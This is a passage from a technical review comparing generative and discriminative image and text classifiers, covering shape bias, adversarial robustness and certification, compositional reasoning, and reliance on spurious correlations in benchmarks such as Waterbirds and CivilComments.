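The generators differ from a ResNet-50 in much more than their training objective. They were trained on at least hundreds of millions of captioned images, while a ResNet-50 was trained on about 1.3 million images. ViT-22B, a discriminative model trained on 4 billion images, also has a strong shape bias, so the amount of data probably explains much of the gap. Jaini and colleagues did not test a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, and they acknowledge that their models also differ in size and image resolution. Li, Kumar and Pathak later removed the difference in data by training generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same images.

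The text encoder, which converts a written label into numbers for the image model, is less likely to be the cause, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder but had a higher shape bias than CLIP. The wording of the labels does matter, however. The generators used a single prompt, "A bad photo of a" followed by the label. CLIP's shape bias was 80 percent with that prompt and 57 percent with its usual 80 prompts, so most of Stable Diffusion's 36-point lead over the usual version of CLIP disappears when both use the same prompt.

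Noise is another possible cause of the shape bias, because it hides fine texture more than overall shape. Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 57 percent, and to 78 percent when the test images were noisy too. Noise alone can therefore produce much of the effect in a discriminative network. But with noise at test time, accuracy over the 17 datasets fell from 56 to 43 percent and error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18, so the noise did not reproduce Imagen's other results. A strong shape bias also doesn't require noise, since Parti reached 92 percent without it. Imagen's low resolution may also contribute, because shrinking images to 64 pixels wide removes some texture before any noise is added, but Stable Diffusion reached 93 percent with images 512 pixels wide.

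Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the cue-conflict test to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. When these models had to choose from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 percent, well below that of people or the image generators. The models, which included GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini, are now several generations old. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias from 49 to 72 percent by changing only the instructions, with little effect on its accuracy.

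They also found that the part of the model that processes the image keeps information about both shape and texture, and that the language model then tends to suppress one of them. A low shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a model failed to detect the shape. An image of a dog with a clock's texture contains evidence for both labels but doesn't determine which is correct, and the test measures which one a model tends to choose.

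### Adversarial attacks and guarantees

ABS resisted attacks on handwritten digits but could not classify photographs well. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested whether diffusion classifiers could do better on CIFAR-10. Their plain diffusion classifier classified only 35.9 percent of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. They therefore built the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which first adjusts the image slightly to raise its likelihood under the diffusion model, without using any label. This added step searches at test time for a more typical image, not for the objects or other causes behind the image.

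The table gives accuracy on 512 images. The adversarially trained network learned from images generated by a diffusion model, with the same kind of perturbations as in the second column.

| Model | No attack | Each value changed by up to 8/255 | L2 distance up to 0.5 | Slight warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Joint energy model | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
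| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Adjustment, then ordinary network | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| RDC | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

RDC did best on the first two kinds of attack without training on perturbed images. But an ordinary discriminative network did nearly as well when given the adjusted images, so most of RDC's robustness to the 8/255 attacks comes from the adjustment. Generative classification adds four points. The plain diffusion classifier lost no accuracy to warping, perhaps because the attack was poorly suited to it.

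Chen and colleagues also show that an optimal diffusion classifier, meaning one that perfectly fits both the training and the test images, would have 100 percent accuracy under these attacks. This result is weaker than it sounds, because such a classifier in effect compares an attacked image with stored examples that include the unattacked original and its correct label.

The 75.7 percent figure depends on how strong the attacks were. The most effective attacks usually follow a model's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the answer. Exact gradients through RDC's adjustment step require so much memory that Chen and colleagues could compute them only for a version with one adjustment step instead of five. That version's accuracy was 69.5 percent under attacks using exact gradients and 69.9 percent under attacks using an approximation, so they conclude that the approximation is good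 enough. They also found that RDC's gradients vary little from run to run, so randomness probably did not weaken the attacks. Nobody has reported testing the full five-step version with exact gradients.

A guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of attack. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), much of the same team first proved a limit on how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. The resulting guarantee was small, covering an average L2 distance of only 0.156. To improve it, they used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other label at most p_B, the result is guaranteed up to an L2 distance of

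R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The shares are estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The method needs a classifier that works on noisy images, so the paper derives a version of the noise-removal score for them. (The printed algorithms omit the minus sign before the error, which would select the worst-fitting label, but the equations include it.) The classifier was right on 91.2 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It was provably right on 82.2 percent for changes up to an L2 distance of 0.25, on 70.7 percent up to 0.5 and on 54.5 percent up to 0.75. The best earlier method reached 76.6, 64.6 and 50.4 percent at the same distances. On ImageNet images reduced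 to 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was 54.4 percent without a guarantee and 38.3 percent with a guarantee up to a distance of 0.5.

These guarantees do not confirm RDC's 75.7 percent, because changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by an L2 distance of 1.74, far beyond the guaranteed distances. The guarantees also require a huge amount of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 labels, a single image takes 100 million network passes, and the paper gives a figure ten times higher.

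Other defences based on diffusion models have scored much lower in later tests. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Its developers reported 70.64 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), its accuracy was 45.83 percent in a later evaluation. Chen and colleagues measured 44.5 percent in their own tests.

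Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small discriminative classifiers on a diffusion model's features and reported 46 percent accuracy for one of them under a standard combination of attacks. Their own results gave reason to doubt that figure, because one of the attacks normally included in the combination reduced accuracy to 33 percent when used alone. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, retested the classifier with attacks that account for its randomness, and its accuracy fell to 17.3 percent.

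Neither of these re-evaluations tested RDC, which classifies images differently. But RDC uses both randomness and optimization at test time. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use either one because new attacks often break such defences.

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model only during training. They train a discriminative network on adversarially perturbed images and reward it for producing features similar to the diffusion model's. For one network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 63.4 to 64.1 percent and ordinary accuracy from 91.1 to 92.3 percent. When they instead used features from DINOv3, CLIP or a model trained to fill in masked patches, training collapsed. They suspect that these features are less stable under perturbation because the models did not learn from noisy images. A diffusion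 model's features can thus improve a discriminative classifier, though the gain here was small and the classifier still needed adversarial training.

### Combinations of objects, attributes and positions

A text-to-image generator can often draw a red cube beside a blue ball, which suggests it can also match such descriptions to images. In the Winoground test, each problem has two images and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some grass in a mug" and "a mug in some grass". A model must choose the right caption for both images, and random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. Li and colleagues report 38.5 percent for Stable Diffusion, 33.0 percent for a large CLIP-type model and 89.5 percent for people. Both models use the same text encoder, so Stable Diffusion's advantage must come from how it relates the text to the image. But when the swapped words described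 relations or attributes, Stable Diffusion scored only 29.2 percent.

Results on simpler scenes are also mixed. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) tested CLIP and Stable Diffusion on computer-generated images of two objects. CLIP could recognize the colours and shapes but did no better than chance at matching each colour to its shape. Stable Diffusion could match them but could not identify which object was on which side.

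*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, testing three versions of Stable Diffusion and five CLIP-type models on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3, the newest version, judged positions better than any other model. Diffusion classifiers roughly matched CLIP on complex attribute tasks, but were worse at recognizing and counting objects. Stable Diffusion 3 was less accurate overall than the earlier versions (39 against 43 percent), although it generates complex scenes much better.

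To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had each version classify images it had generated, using only those that three people had judged correct. The versions that generated scenes more accurately also classified these images more accurately. When Stable Diffusion 3 classified images from the other two versions, its accuracy on scenes with two objects fell by as much as 38 points, although the tasks were of the same kind and the images differed in style. A diffusion classifier can therefore fail under a distribution shift even when its generative model can draw the scene correctly.

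Weighting all noise levels equally, as is usual, was part of the problem. On some images from another version of Stable Diffusion, Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy was zero at more than half of the noise levels. With very little noise, the caption had little effect on the network's output, and with very heavy noise, the original image was lost, so only intermediate levels were informative. Jeong and colleagues used 5 percent of each benchmark to learn better weights and another 5 percent to check them. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy from 63 to 98 percent on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30 to 42 percent on a test of spatial relations. The model evidently contained information that equal weighting did not extract. However, the new weights came from labelled examples of the test distribution, which wouldn't be available after an unexpected shift.

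These tests mostly involve familiar combinations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) also tested combinations of colours, objects and relations that were missing from the training data. The diffusion classifier generalized best when an image contained one object, but ViLT, a discriminative transformer that processes the image and the text together, was by far the best with two. Processing image and text together thus seems to have helped more with two objects than generating images did.

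*DIFFCZSL* (2026) uses diffusion features to help train a CLIP-based model that recognizes pairs of attributes and objects, much as Huang and colleagues use them to assist a discriminative model for adversarial robustness. Its published examples include both successes and errors, but a few selected images aren't enough to establish how often the method helps. In one error, the model with diffusion features labelled a picture of a "thick book" as "thin book", while an ordinary CLIP-based model answered "dented box".

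## Generative classifiers on data with spurious correlations

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data to remove the image generators' advantage in training data. They used five standard datasets on which ordinary classifiers often fail under distribution shift.

### Five benchmarks

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds. Most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so the background is the spurious feature.
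- In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, which may stain or collect its samples differently.
- FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use. The test images come from later years, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
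- In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments. The spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women, Muslims or Black people, which is more common in toxic comments.

The generative classifiers for images are diffusion models, which score each label by how well they remove noise. For text, Li and colleagues trained a language model that predicts a comment one token at a time, after a special first token that gives the label. To classify a new comment x, the program runs the model once with each label y and computes

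log p(x|y) = sum over i of log p(x_i | all earlier tokens, y).

It chooses the label with the higher total.

Developers rarely know in advance which distribution shift will affect their model, so Li and colleagues chose all settings by class-balanced accuracy on held-out in-distribution data, without using group labels.

The table compares the generative classifiers with four discriminative methods. Standard training minimizes the average loss. Learning from Failure trains one network to rely on the shortcut and a second that gives more weight to the examples that are hard for the first. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains another with the examples the first got wrong included more often. Class balancing trains the network on equal numbers of examples from each class. The first number in each cell is in-distribution accuracy. The second is accuracy at the new hospital for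 Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 86.4 / 28.9 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 / 50.5 | 90.8 / 34.0 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 66.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
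| FMoW | 51.1 / 27.5 | 49.6 / 31.0 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 87.9 / 49.4 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its lead over the best discriminative method ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. The plotted results for each diffusion classifier come from a single training run, so the half-point lead is weak evidence of an advantage on CelebA.

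Two of the methods designed to counter shortcuts often did worse than standard training. Both look for rare groups among the examples that are hard for a first model, but *DDB* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) points out that examples can be hard for other reasons. Researchers also commonly tune such methods on held-out data with group labels, according to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), but Li and colleagues' rules did not allow this.

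On CivilComments, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher than that of standard training, but its in-distribution accuracy was 11 points lower. LaBonte and colleagues count 7.85 harmless comments for every toxic one, so a program that labeled every comment harmless would miss all the toxic ones but still be right about 89 percent of the time, more often than the generative classifier.

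Average accuracy on such data depends heavily on how readily a classifier labels comments toxic. Li and colleagues' general algorithm multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), but their description of the text classifier omits p(y). This amounts to assuming that toxic and harmless comments are equally common, which makes the classifier more likely to label a comment toxic. Part of the gain in worst-group accuracy may come from this lower threshold rather than from better features.

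Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy under shift against in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, the generative classifiers had effective robustness, meaning they were more accurate under shift than the trend for discriminative classifiers predicts. On Waterbirds and FMoW, they followed the same trend but had higher accuracy on both measures. The large gain on Waterbirds is therefore about what the trend predicts for any classifier with 96.8 percent in-distribution accuracy, although the best discriminative method in the table reached only 90.8 percent.

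The image classifiers were trained from scratch except for the network that compresses images for the diffusion models, which was pretrained on other photographs. Li and colleagues tested replacing this network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset separately. Accuracy at the new Camelyon17 hospital rose from 90.8 to 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 percent. The pretrained network thus accounts for more than a third of the lead on Waterbirds.

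### A training signal that doesn't fade

Li and colleagues attribute these results to how little discriminative training changes a network once it classifies the training examples correctly and confidently. If the network gives the right label a probability of p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p, so the example changes the network less as p approaches 1.

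Suppose 950 training comments fit a shortcut and 50 do not. At the start, p is 0.5 for every comment, and the gradients add up to 500. Once the shortcut has raised p to 0.99 for the 950, they contribute only 9.5, while the 50 exceptions, at p = 0.01, contribute 49.5. After the network has also memorized the exceptions, raising their p to 0.99, the total is 10. A generative model never reaches this point, because it can always make a training comment a little more probable.

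To test this explanation, Li and colleagues measured gradients during training on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradients soon vanished, and the minority's started high but eventually shrank too. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, which grew slightly. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a large gradient may come from spelling or word order.

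A second experiment is more informative because it used the same architecture for every objective. If the label token comes before the comment, the language model learns p(x|y). If the label comes after, the model learns p(x) from predicting the words and p(y|x) from predicting the label. Training can also compute the loss on the label alone, as in an ordinary discriminative classifier.

| Position of the label | What the model learns to predict | In-distribution | Worst group |
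|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Label only | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Last | Words and label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| First | Words, given the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning to generate the comments did not help when the label came last, which rules out, at least in this experiment, the idea that generative training simply produces better features. A perfect model would give the same answers with either order, because p(x) p(y|x) and p(x|y) p(y) are two ways of writing the same joint distribution. But an imperfect model can predict a final label from a single word without relating the rest of the comment to it. When the label comes first, it can help predict every word.

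The 26-point difference probably overstates the benefit, because this architecture performed poorly as a discriminative classifier. The main comparison used a different transformer, which reached 53.3 percent with standard training. *Generative vs Discriminative?*, by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, even reports lower worst-group accuracy for generative classifiers than for discriminative ones in tests that included CivilComments.

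Model size is another possible explanation. The diffusion models have 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and that on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped. But the largest, ResNet-152, has only about 60 million parameters, and the image experiments include no discriminative network with the diffusion model's architecture. The evidence against a size effect is better for text, where the discriminative model in the main comparison was larger than the generative one (67 million parameters against 42 million).

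Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, a smaller classifier was considerably more accurate at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger one overfitted.

Researchers can also inspect a generative classifier by drawing samples from it, as Grenander recommended. As training progressed, Li and colleagues repeatedly generated a CelebA portrait from the same starting noise. The later portraits suggested that the model was assigning a higher probability to images of blond men, and so was learning a weaker link between hair colour and gender.

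The quality of the samples is a poor guide to accuracy, though. The CelebA model already had 90 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes, when its portraits still had obvious flaws. To see why this is possible, suppose we mix a good model with a bad one that ignores the label:

p_mix(x|y) = λ p_good(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_bad(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so if the labels are equally common, the mixture ranks them exactly as the good model does. With λ = 0.01, 99 percent of the mixture's samples would come from the bad model, but the mixture would still classify as accurately as the good model.

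### A worked linear example

Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a setting simple enough to analyze by hand. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. Its core feature follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation s. Its spurious feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. Its many other features are pure noise.

Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class, with separate centres but the same spread. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. When features vary independently within a class, as here, the weight is

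weight = difference between the class means / variance within a class.

The core feature has means of +1 and −1, so its weight is 2/s². The spurious feature has a mean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when y is +1, and −0.8 when y is −1. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. With unlimited data, the noise features get a weight of zero.

In the minority group, the spurious feature has the wrong sign, so LDA classifies an example with y = +1 correctly only if the core feature's contribution exceeds 4.4. With s = 0.15, the core weight is 88.9, so the core feature only has to exceed 0.05, which it practically always does because its mean is 1. With s = 0.6, the core weight is only 5.6, so the core feature has to exceed 0.8, which happens 63 percent of the time.

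| | s = 0.15 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of core feature | 88.9 | 5.6 |
| Weight of spurious feature | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Majority accuracy | 100% | 99.9% |
| Minority accuracy | 100% | 63% |
| Average accuracy | 100% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy using the core feature alone | 100% | 95.2% |

With s = 0.6, using the shortcut raises average accuracy by one point and lowers minority accuracy by 32. LDA gives the shortcut somewhat too much weight because it models a two-valued feature as Gaussian. An exact generative model would use the log odds, ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, as the weight, but its minority accuracy would still be only 84 percent. Even an exact generative classifier uses the shortcut when the core feature is unreliable, because the shortcut does help predict the label in the training distribution.

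A perfect discriminative classifier would do the same, since both would compute the true p(y|x). Any advantage of generative training must therefore come from what an imperfect model learns from limited data. Li and colleagues examined this by comparing LDA with logistic regression, a linear discriminative classifier, on data with 1,024 noise features and s = 0.15. The two had similar in-distribution accuracy, but LDA was almost equally accurate on majority and minority groups. LDA gave the shortcut very little weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands.

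The likely reason is that logistic regression can memorize these examples with small weights. When a straight boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary is given by the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Getting that score from the core feature alone takes a weight of about 1 or more. But each example has its own pattern of noise. With a variance of 0.36 per feature, the squared length of this pattern is about 1,024 × 0.36, or 369, so weights that follow it can add 1 to the example's score with a squared length of only 1/369. Memorizing a hundred examples this way takes smaller weights than learning the core feature, so keeping the weights small does little to favor that feature over the shortcut.

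When Li and colleagues increased s to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

### Where each kind of classifier does better

Li and colleagues mapped these reversals by training both classifiers on 32 examples at a time while varying the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise. They coloured each combination by which classifier did better and called the result a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

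The spurious feature takes the values +B and −B, where B is the size of the shortcut. With plenty of data, B makes no difference to LDA. Doubling B doubles the difference between the means and quadruples the variance, so the weight halves and the shortcut contributes as much as before. A larger B makes logistic regression favor the shortcut more, because a smaller weight produces the same score.

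The diagrams have three main regions:

- With little noise, the discriminative classifier does better both in and out of distribution.
- With a lot of noise, the generative classifier usually does better on both, because the discriminative one overfits to the noise.
- With moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut, the discriminative classifier does better in distribution and the generative one does better out of distribution.

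The fourth possibility, that the generative classifier is better only in distribution, almost never occurred. As s increased, the generative classifier relied more on the spurious and noise features. Li and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch", because neither approach is always better, even in this simple setting.

They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative classifier wins on both measures, CelebA and CivilComments in the region where each classifier wins on one, and Camelyon17 on the border. But they chose these placements from the results, because they had no direct way to measure B or the noise in a collection of photographs. The diagrams therefore can't yet predict which approach will suit a new dataset.

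Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) favours features that vary little within a class, which suggests that generative classifiers should struggle when spurious features vary less than core ones. Li and colleagues expect core features to be the most consistent. That is plausible for the colour of blond hair but less so for the shape of an animal, which changes with its pose. A hospital's label printed in the same corner of every scan would be far more consistent than the appearance of the disease.

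### Pretrained discriminative models

Training from scratch allows a fair comparison of objectives, but developers usually start from a pretrained model. LaBonte and colleagues did so for three of the five datasets. They took ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and trained them on each dataset with some form of class balancing. The table compares worst-group accuracy.

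| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training from scratch | 32.2 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Generative classifier | 79.4 | 69.4 | 61.4 |
| Pretrained discriminative model, class-balanced | 81.1 | 74.1 | 77.6 |

The pretrained discriminative models, trained without group labels, did better than the generative classifiers on all three benchmarks. The CivilComments scores may not be comparable, because the benchmark has two versions. LaBonte and colleagues used the one that merges all mentions of demographic groups into a single spurious feature. In a version with more groups, a model is more likely to do very badly on at least one of them.

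The best way to balance the classes depended on whether the rare group was in the larger or smaller class. One method discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. In CelebA, the rare blond men are in the smaller class, so discarding portraits of non-blond people more than triples the blond men's share of the data. In Waterbirds, the larger class is land birds, which includes a rare group photographed on water. Discarding land birds leaves fewer than a third of the examples in that group and lowers worst-group accuracy.

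Another method keeps all the data and samples the smaller class more often. With this method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training, probably because the network overfitted to a few repeated examples. The best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments came from discarding some of the larger class and repeating examples from the smaller class to make up the remaining difference.

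LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy if the classes were suitably balanced. They tested models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Li and colleagues' finding that larger discriminative models don't help may therefore apply mainly to models trained from scratch.

Li and colleagues also tested pretraining. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better than one trained from scratch but still fell far short of the generative classifier's effective robustness. They call the comparison unfair to the generative classifier because the ResNet-50 had seen 1.2 million extra labelled images. The same objection applies to the table above. Full pretraining might have improved the generative classifier too, but neither study tested this.

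The discriminative models also take much less compute to run, because Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier needs 200 passes per image on the three image datasets with two labels and about 8,200 on FMoW.

Group labels made little difference to the choice of a pretrained model. LaBonte and colleagues selected the balancing method either by worst-group accuracy on labelled held-out data or by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels. Both criteria led to the same methods and scores.

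Other methods use group labels in training. Group DRO, for example, minimizes the loss of the worst group, and DFR retrains only a network's final layer on examples balanced across groups. Li and colleagues ran DFR without group labels, so it could balance only the classes, and their table lists it as class balancing. Their results therefore don't show how generative classifiers compare with methods that train with group labels.

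A generative model can also supply the rare examples that a discriminative classifier needs. Parast and colleagues start from pictures that an ordinary classifier classifies easily, since these usually fit the shortcut. Given a picture of a water bird on water, for example, their program outlines the bird and uses Stable Diffusion to replace it with a land bird. It discards an edited picture if the change has not made the original classifier less confident in the old label, or if the new bird contributes too little to the new label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset.

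Parast and colleagues report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks. Their program needs no group labels, but someone has to specify that the bird is the part that matters. That specification is a structural assumption, much like the one that removed the background from the cow and camel example.

*Chroma-VAE*, a method from 2022, assumes instead that a shortcut takes little information to describe. It first trains a variational autoencoder that also classifies, so that the shortcut ends up in a small part of the latent variables. It then trains a second classifier on the remaining latent variables. Its developers had found that generative models alone were not enough to prevent shortcut learning.

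### Tests on medical images

Medical images are an important practical case because hospitals use different equipment and procedures. On Camelyon17, the generative classifier had an error rate of 9.2 percent at the new hospital, compared with 21.7 percent for standard training.

*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier for blood cell types. In tests that simulated changes in imaging conditions, its accuracy was 85.4 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for discriminative models. When training data were scarce, its balanced accuracy was 96.2 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for discriminative models.

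On ordinary test images the differences were smaller and less consistent. CytoDiffusion was more accurate than two modern discriminative networks on three of four datasets, beating the better one by 0.2 to 1.5 points. On the fourth, it scored 96.5 percent, against 98.7 percent for one of those networks and 99.2 percent for the best published method. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (Favero, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that diffusion classifiers are competitive with discriminative ones on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions.

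Deltadahl and colleagues also argue that CytoDiffusion has learned the real form of the cells rather than shortcuts. Ten specialists in blood diseases looked at 2,880 real and generated images and could tell them apart only 52.3 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The cell types they named for the generated images matched the labels used to generate them 98.6 percent of the time. The generator must therefore represent the features that experts use.

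But a convincing image also needs realistic staining and lighting, so the generator must represent those as well. The experiment doesn't show how much weight the classifier gives to each. A more direct test would add a known shortcut, for example by staining one type of cell darker in the training images and another type darker in the test images.

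## Controlled tests in which generative classifiers rely on shortcuts

Two groups of researchers have put known shortcuts into training data to see whether generative classifiers use them. Both found that generative classifiers do, sometimes more than discriminative classifiers do.

### Two small networks on the same data

In a 2026 workshop paper, Kasa and colleagues object that earlier studies often compared classifiers that differed in architecture as well as training objective. They therefore trained two networks of nearly equal size on the same synthetic data. As in Li and colleagues' linear example, each data point has a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and some pure noise features.

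The discriminative network has 17,410 parameters and learns p(y|x). The generative network, of a type called MADE, has 18,440 parameters and learns p(x|y) by predicting the features one after another:

p(x|y) = p(x_1|y) × p(x_2|x_1, y) × p(x_3|x_1, x_2, y) × ...

Each factor is a bell curve, and the network calculates its centre and width from the label and the earlier features. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and used the same optimizer and stopping rule. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers removed the spurious feature.

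The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while MADE learned a curved, distorted boundary that favoured the majority group and failed once the spurious feature was gone. MADE had lower overall and worst-group accuracy than the discriminative network with small, medium and large training sets. Adding noise features hardly affected the discriminative network but reduced MADE's accuracy to near chance. A shortage of parameters can't explain this, because with 64 noise features MADE had 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network had 25,346.

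Kasa and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two transformers, and the discriminative one again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy. The transformers shared most of their design, but the generative transformer predicted each feature using only the earlier ones, while the discriminative transformer processed all the features at once.

These are the best-controlled comparisons in the paper, but MADE's failure may come more from a poor fit to the data than from generative classification itself. Within each label, the features vary independently, so MADE's best possible fit gives each feature its own bell curve with the correct mean and variance. That is the same model as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which has a straight boundary and gives noise features no weight. MADE's boundary was curved, so training must have ended far from the best fit. MADE's accuracy also barely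 improved when the core feature became more reliable, which Kasa and colleagues attribute to its distorted density estimate.

Even the best fit would misrepresent the spurious feature. Within each label, that feature forms two clusters, one with 90 percent of the examples and one with 10 percent, and neither a single bell curve nor the generative transformer can represent two clusters. But this limitation alone need not cause heavy reliance on the shortcut. LDA shares it, yet gave the shortcut very little weight in the linear example when the core feature was reliable.

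### How a shortcut becomes part of p(x|y)

According to Kasa and colleagues, their results arise because a generative classifier models p(x|y), so it must capture everything that tends to accompany the label, including spurious features. An example that lacks the usual spurious feature then has a low probability under its correct label.

Suppose 90 percent of negative film reviews in the training data are in Shakespearean English, compared with 10 percent of positive ones. A new review is positive but Shakespearean, so its style is 9 times as probable in a negative review as in a positive one. If its content is 20 times as probable in a positive review as in a negative one, the positive label is still more probable, by 20 to 9.

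This explains why a generative classifier uses a shortcut, but not why it would rely on it more than a discriminative classifier does. Perfect classifiers of both kinds would use the shortcut equally, so the difference must come from imperfect learning.

An imperfect model might be counting the same evidence repeatedly. Once "'tis" has indicated the style, an exact model assigns a later "doth" a similarly high probability under either label. A weaker model might still give each such word 1.4 times as much probability in a negative review as in a positive one. Eight of these words would multiply the odds of "negative" by about 15, lowering the probability of "positive" from 69 to 13 percent. No experiment has tested this explanation.

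### Writing style and toxic comments

Kasa and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with real text. They used a language model to rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In training, they paired slang with positive sentences and Shakespearean English with negative ones in 50 to 90 percent of cases, and at test time they assigned the styles at random. They compared BERT, a discriminative model, with a generative classifier based on GPT-2.

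When style and sentiment were paired in 90 percent of cases, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero and BERT's was about 27 percent, so BERT also relied heavily on style. Both models had an overall accuracy of about 90 percent. That figure can't have been measured on a test set with random styles, because the four combinations of style and sentiment would then be about equally common, and a model that failed on one of them could score at most 75 percent. A model that judged by style alone would score 90 percent on data that kept the 90 percent pairing.

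GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every strength of pairing between style and sentiment. This was true even at 50 percent, where the two are unrelated, so part of the gap is probably due to GPT-2 being a weaker classifier. But the gap widened steadily as the pairing became stronger, which suggests that GPT-2 also relied more on the shortcut. General difficulty with Shakespearean English would not explain the widening, since it should affect positive and negative reviews alike.

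The researchers also tested four kinds of model on CivilComments, the collection of toxic and harmless online comments. Two of these are trained to predict text but classify in a single pass. One is a GPT-2 that takes the comment as input and predicts the label as the next token. The other is a masked model, which is trained to fill in hidden words and predicts the label the same way. Each cell of the table gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The first three columns show models trained from scratch, by number of parameters.

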